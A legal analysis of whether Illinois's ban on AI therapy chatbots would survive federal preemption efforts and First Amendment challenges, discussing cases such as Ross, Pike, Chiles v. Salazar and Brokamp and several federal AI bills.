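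The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant commerce clause. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws violate it.

The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states, and the Supreme Court let the ban stand. As Bullock reads the decision, a state law generally survives unless it purposefully discriminates against businesses from other states. The Court also rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid if it affects how people do business elsewhere, which weakens the order's complaint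 about states that regulate beyond their borders.

Challengers therefore prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, a law that treats everyone alike can still fail if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how courts should apply this test but did not abolish it.

A challenge to the Illinois Act under *Pike* would have some basis. The Act closes the Illinois market to AI therapy products, many of which come from other states, and shields therapists licensed in Illinois from competition. IDFPR advertised the Act as protecting those therapists' jobs. A challenger could also argue that the ban's benefits are doubtful because chatbots help some patients.

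I think these arguments would probably fail, for reasons that follow from the two cases.

The Act distinguishes between licensed people and everyone else, so it excludes chatbot companies from Chicago and San Francisco alike. It also interferes less with other states than California's pork law did. Farmers who wanted to sell in California had to change how they raised pigs, whereas Ash could block new users in Illinois and operate unchanged elsewhere.

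The *Pike* decision offers little support for striking down a safety law. It concerned an Arizona rule requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there, which promoted the state's growers. The Court noted that it was not dealing with safety legislation, where it had long accepted local regulation. Whether AI therapy does more good than harm is also a policy question, and according to the lead opinion in *Ross*, such choices usually belong to voters and their representatives. *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says more generally that the administration's likely legal theories "may face significant obstacles in court".

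### Does the Act make AI less truthful?

The order's other main theory relies on the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under this theory, if a state requires a company to alter its AI's truthful answers, the company would mislead customers who expect accurate answers, and so would break federal law by obeying state law. If that is right, federal law overrides the state law under conflict preemption.

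The FTC proposed a policy statement along these lines in July 2026, by a vote of 2 to 0, and invited comments until the end of the month. According to the FTC (2026), AI companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives. The agency cited Colorado's AI Act, which the state had already repealed, as an example of a law that appears to force companies to do this, and called it "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

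Bullock had raised several objections to the theory before the FTC published its proposal:

- Colorado's law did not appear to require any false output, and it covered only discrimination that was already unlawful.
- An untruthful output need not be deceptive if the company tells customers enough to prevent them from being misled.
- The FTC does not seem ever to have used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.
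- A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, although companies could cite it in court. This would apply equally to a final version.

The theory fits the Illinois Act even less well. The Act restricts who may provide a service and does not require a chatbot to produce false output. A company can comply by withdrawing its product and telling users why, as Ash's maker did. Section 20(b) bars therapists from letting AI detect a client's emotions, but this limits which AI output therapists may use and does not make that output less accurate.

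The strongest case for applying the theory would involve a general-purpose assistant whose developer, worried by the Act's broad definition of therapy, made it withhold accurate information about depression from people in Illinois. The FTC could argue that this misled users who expected a full answer. But an assistant that openly refuses to answer does not mislead users, and the Act exempts educational materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A law against deception applies more naturally to a chatbot that falsely presents itself as a licensed therapist than to a state that bans such chatbots.

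The FCC's proposed disclosure standard poses little threat to the Act, because it would cover what companies report about their AI models, while the Act's only disclosure rule covers what therapists tell their clients. The FCC may also lack the authority to set such a standard, because the Communications Act covers telecommunications services and AI is not one. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who called the attempt to stretch that statute "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

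### How the states have responded

Illinois officials have said little in public about how federal action might affect the Act. When Pritzker signed it, Engadget quoted Morgan on people in crisis who "unknowingly turned to AI for help" and Treto on the need for trained experts. Neither quotation mentioned the federal government. After the December 2025 order, the Illinois attorney general's office did not respond to questions from S&P Global. The state has kept the Act in force, and Morgan's 2026 bill would loosen it only for clinical research.

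Other states have continued to pass AI laws. They enacted 145 in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to MultiState figures reported by S&P Global. In December 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said in an announcement that state regulation was still expanding and that interest in it was bipartisan (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

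By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots. Five of them, including Colorado and Tennessee, acted after Illinois. Colorado gave up its broad AI law in the same period, which suggests that a narrow rule about therapy is easier to defend politically than a general one about discrimination.

Tennessee's ban is more revealing because conservative states should be the most sensitive to pressure from a Republican administration. Axios reported that the White House had been intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked. That pressure may have been too weak to stop Tennessee's ban, or the White House may never have objected to this type of law.

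## Whether a therapy licensing law would survive

The most natural argument that the Illinois Act would survive an attempt at federal preemption runs as follows:

1. States license health professions under their police power.
2. Courts presume that Congress does not displace such laws unless it clearly says so.
3. The Illinois Act is a licensing law.
4. So the Act survives.

### Testing the argument

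States have a well-established power to license health professions. In 1926 the Supreme Court held that any right to practise medicine is "subordinate to the police power of the States". Licensing is much newer for professions that work mainly by talking. The first state bill to license counsellors dates from 1976, and California began licensing them only in 2009. This shorter history matters little for preemption but is relevant to whether such laws violate free speech.

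The presumption against preemption is real too, but it helps less than the argument suggests. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), the Supreme Court said it would assume that Congress leaves the states' historic police powers alone unless displacing them is its "clear and manifest purpose". The presumption is most useful when a federal statute is silent or ambiguous about state law, and it gives little help against a clause that expressly preempts state law. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court declined to apply any presumption to a statute with such a clause and looked at the plain wording instead. Even a court that still applied the presumption could use it only to settle doubts about the wording. Recent proposals in Congress to override state AI laws have used express clauses, so the exemptions in those clauses matter more than the presumption.

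The argument is weakest where it calls the whole Act a licensing law. Section 20(a), which reserves therapy for licensed people, fits that description because it binds everyone. Section 20(b) specifically limits how therapists use AI. Illinois could correctly reply that states have long regulated how licensed people practise, not just who gets a licence. But the federal proposals mostly distinguish between laws that single out AI and laws that do not, and section 20(b) plainly singles it out.

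Section 20(a) has a smaller weakness. It mentions AI, and state officials promoted the Act as a ban on AI therapy, so an opponent could argue that the section's general wording disguises a rule aimed at AI. Illinois could respond that Morgan's first draft had the same rule without mentioning AI.

### Three federal texts

Congress has considered or received three texts that would each treat the Act differently. The 2025 moratorium is the broadest. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, is a set of nonbinding recommendations to Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026.

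Every outcome in the table is an inference, because no court or federal official has applied any of these texts to the Illinois Act.

| Text | Operative words | Section 20(a): who may offer therapy | Section 20(b): how therapists use AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, as the House passed it | No enforcement of laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI | Uncertain | Blocked for ten years |
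| White House framework | Preempts "undue burdens" but spares "laws of general applicability" | Survives, with a possible exception for peer support | Probably preempted |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Preempts laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | Survives | Survives |

Neither the moratorium nor the framework mentions professional licensing, nor does the official summary of the Obernolte–Trahan draft. The moratorium did exempt laws that streamline licensing, but only if they made AI easier to adopt.

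The moratorium would almost certainly have blocked section 20(b). *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act's Proposed Moratorium On State AI Legislation* (Metnick, 2025), a law firm's guide for healthcare organisations, listed state health laws that the moratorium would preempt. They included a California law that stops health insurers from using AI to deny coverage without enough human oversight, and a Utah law that makes health professionals disclose their use of generative AI. Section 20(b)(3), which requires a therapist to review AI treatment plans, closely resembles the California law.

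Section 20(a) is a harder case. Metnick thought the exceptions implied that the moratorium would affect only laws that treat AI differently from other systems. That reading favours Illinois. A chatbot company could raise the Senate memo's objection that the exception compared AI only with other systems, not with people.

The White House framework is more favourable to section 20(a). It would preserve the states' "traditional police powers" to enforce generally applicable laws against AI developers and users, including laws that protect consumers. The National Governors Association's *In Summary*, a guide to the framework, likewise says it preserves some state authority over such laws. The framework would also stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI "for activity that would be lawful if performed without AI". Offering therapy without a licence is unlawful in Illinois with or without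 AI, so this restriction on states would not protect a company that sells an AI therapist.

Peer support could be an exception. In Illinois, someone who has lived through depression may lawfully encourage others, but the Act's peer support exemption is unlikely to cover a chatbot. If IDFPR fined a company whose chatbot offered only that kind of encouragement, the company could argue that the state was burdening an activity that is lawful for people.

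Section 20(b) would be much less likely to survive. It bars therapists from having software judge a client's mood, which they may lawfully do themselves. Illinois would have to argue that the burden on therapists is not "undue" because the limits protect patients. The framework does not define "undue," so a bill that copied its wording would leave the question to the courts.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft poses the least danger to the Illinois Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the state laws the draft would preempt as those "specifically targeting the development of AI models". The draft itself uses "regulating" instead of "targeting", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Illinois Act neither targets nor regulates model development. The draft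 also exempts generally applicable laws and laws on the use or deployment of AI, and these exemptions cover both parts of the Act. Its preemption clause would expire after three years.

Lawyers and policy analysts have read the draft similarly, though they do not discuss Illinois's therapy law. *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, concludes that laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would be unaffected. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* is a little more cautious, saying that a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve than one that requires changes to a model's training or design before release. The Illinois Act requires no such changes, although the developer of a general-purpose assistant might retrain it to avoid anything that looks like therapy.

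The draft does threaten a different Illinois law, which covers the safety of the most advanced AI models. Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office listed this law, along with California's and New York's, among those the federal government would take over. Some AI safety groups said the preemption clause would reach further in practice than its wording suggests. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake".

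### Congress in December 2026

Since June, Congress has moved away from preemption. In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards for the most advanced models, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

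Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. It is now one of three serious bills on advanced AI, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The Obernolte–Trahan draft would still preempt some state laws if Congress returned to it.

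These bills are mainly about the most capable models, so a preemption clause in one of them might not affect therapy laws. A federal chatbot law could matter more to Illinois, and the Future of Privacy Forum counts five major proposals for one. A chatbot law with a broad preemption clause might put section 20(a) at risk, even though that section applies to everyone.

### Chiles v. Salazar

The First Amendment is a more immediate threat to the Act, because a challenger could rely on it without any new federal law. The outcome of such a case often depends on how strictly the court examines the state's reasons:

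- Under *rational basis review*, the law only has to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Most laws pass.
- Under *intermediate scrutiny*, the state must show that the law advances an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
- Under *strict scrutiny*, the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means available. Few laws pass.

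The most important case is *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 31 March 2026. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only talk therapy, argued that the ban violated her freedom of speech. Two lower courts treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct, applied rational basis review and refused to block it.

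The Supreme Court reversed by 8 votes to 1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles's speech does not become conduct just because a state calls it a "treatment". The law also favoured one viewpoint, because a counsellor could support a young client's gender transition but could not help a client who wanted to become comfortable with their birth sex. The Court ruled that strict scrutiny applied and sent the case back, so it did not itself strike down the ban.

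In August 2025, two months before the Supreme Court heard the case, Rinehart wrote that the decision could provide "a clear roadmap" for challenging the Illinois Act's ban. Paul Sherman of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, had pointed the case out to him.

The argument against the Act is that a therapy chatbot only exchanges words with people, and after *Chiles*, a state cannot avoid the First Amendment by calling those words treatment. The Act applies to them because their subject is mental health, and courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its subject. Under that standard, Illinois would have to prove that no restriction short of a ban would work.

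### How Illinois could answer

Illinois's best answer is that section 20(a) limits who may practise, not what they may say. The Act does not restrict the views a licensed therapist may express on a client's problems. Writing for the majority in *Chiles*, Gorsuch drew a similar distinction: licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for a profession, but this does not give states a right to dictate a professional's point of view.

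In a concurring opinion, Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, suggested that laws on speech in doctors' and counsellors' offices might deserve a less demanding test if they do not favour a viewpoint. But no other justice joined the opinion, and the two justices left the question open. The majority also thought that counsellor licensing, which began in 1976, was too recent to show the kind of long tradition that can exempt a law from strict scrutiny.

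Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have given states much more room to regulate. She argued that a clinician's words are "a tool employed to treat patients" and not a contribution to public debate (*Chiles v. Salazar*, abridged by Barnett and Blackman, 2026). That reasoning would comfortably protect the Illinois Act, but eight justices rejected it.

Illinois could also argue that a chatbot's output is not protected speech, which is an unsettled question. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that it is protected, but discusses a suit against Character.AI by a mother whose teenage son killed himself after exchanging messages with a chatbot. At an early stage, a federal district court refused to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. The case later settled, so no appeals court ruled on whether the chatbot's output was protected.

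Winning this point might not be enough for Illinois. When xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act, it relied partly on its employees' "speech-based editorial decisions" in developing the model, and a therapy company could do the same. It could also rely on its users' right to receive information, which does not depend on whether software can speak.

Section 20(b) is easier to defend against a free speech claim because it restricts much less speech than section 20(a), which keeps a whole category of speakers out of the market. Under section 20(b), therapists can still say whatever they like to clients in their own words. The ban on emotion detection restricts a kind of analysis more than it restricts speech, and courts are usually lenient about factual disclosures like the notice that clients must receive before AI processes a recorded session. However, section 20(b) is easier to preempt than section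 20(a).

### The teletherapy ruling

On 24 June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied *Chiles* to a licensing rule in *Brokamp v. District of Columbia*. Elizabeth Brokamp, a Virginia counsellor, wanted to treat clients in Washington by video and telephone, but the District required her to get a second licence. She sued, represented by the Institute for Justice, and won.

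The judge held that Brokamp's counselling was speech, because it consisted essentially of talking to clients. He did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied, since the rule failed even intermediate scrutiny, for two reasons:

- The District had no evidence that unlicensed counsellors had harmed anyone there. When it adopted the rule, its own officials had testified that there was no demonstrated public need for it.
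- The District could have recognised Virginia licences instead. It had let some counsellors from elsewhere treat its residents remotely during the pandemic, and it offered no evidence that this had hurt anyone.

Brokamp objected only to the need for a licence, not to any restriction on her views, and that was enough for the court to examine the District's reasons closely. This weakens Illinois's claim that a rule about who may practise is safe.

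Even so, a court could fairly easily distinguish the ruling from a case about a chatbot. Brokamp had a doctorate and a valid licence from a state with similar requirements, while a chatbot has no licence. The judge considered the rule only as applied to Brokamp and did not strike it down for everyone. His decision does not bind courts in Illinois, and a federal appeals court had earlier upheld New York's licensing law for mental health counsellors, partly because the state's legislature had made detailed findings about harm.

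Illinois would therefore need good evidence of harm. The example of the fictional drug user would help little in court. Reports of real people harmed by chatbots would help more, especially if the products were marketed as therapy. The state's claim that the Act protects therapists' jobs would not help, because the District had to justify its rule by the harm it prevented.

The social workers who developed the Illinois bill are worried about the decision. NASW-IL's *Federal Court Applies Chiles v. Salazar to Teletherapy Licensing Challenge* calls the ruling narrow and tells members that their licensing requirements have not changed, but warns that standards for professional qualifications could become more vulnerable if courts treat therapy mainly as speech. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) similarly expects *Chiles* to make it harder for states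 to defend laws on medical practice by calling the speech they regulate professional.

### Utah's less restrictive law

A challenger would probably point to Utah to show that Illinois could protect people without a ban. Utah's HB 452, passed in 2025, allows mental health chatbots but requires disclosure, restricts advertising and protects users' privacy. Rinehart recommended it as an alternative to the Illinois approach soon after Pritzker signed the Act.

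Disclosure would address one of Morgan's main complaints, that people were using online therapy without knowing they were talking to a chatbot. It would do much less to address the other, that AI cannot recognise when someone is in crisis. A suicidal person who knows they are talking to a chatbot may still follow its advice.

Whether that difference saves the Act depends largely on the level of scrutiny. Under intermediate scrutiny, Illinois would not need the least restrictive law, so it could plausibly argue that disclosure leaves too much of the danger in place. Under strict scrutiny, it would also have the much harder task of explaining why it could not combine disclosure with narrower rules, such as a duty to refer users in crisis to a human. The challenger could add that patients can already sue over harmful products, and Gorsuch noted in *Chiles* that malpractice law restricts speech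 less because patients must prove an injury.

Utah's requirement that chatbots disclose that they are AI necessarily applies only to AI, so a federal law like the moratorium would be more likely to preempt it than to preempt section 20(a). A state that chose disclosure to avoid a free speech problem would therefore run a greater risk of preemption.

### Lawsuits so far

As of December 2026, no lawsuit against the Illinois Act was known. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026), a July survey of cases that use *Chiles*, does not mention one. It describes two challenges to other technology laws. xAI challenged a Colorado law that was repealed before any court ruled on the argument. The software company RealPage is challenging New York's restrictions on algorithms that recommend rents. New York answered that its law targets unlawful price-fixing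 and only incidentally affects speech.

Illinois could argue that a therapy chatbot's speech is part of illegal conduct, like an agreement to fix prices, because practising therapy without a licence is unlawful. But fixing prices is illegal however people do it, whereas the only unlawful thing a therapy chatbot does is talk. A court might well find the argument circular, since it uses the licensing law to justify that law's own restriction on speech.

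A challenger could sue before being fined. Chiles sued before Colorado had taken any action against her, and the Supreme Court agreed that the threat of enforcement was enough. Brokamp had standing because the licensing rule forced her to turn clients away. Ash's maker has been turning away people in Illinois since August 2025, so it could probably sue on the same basis.
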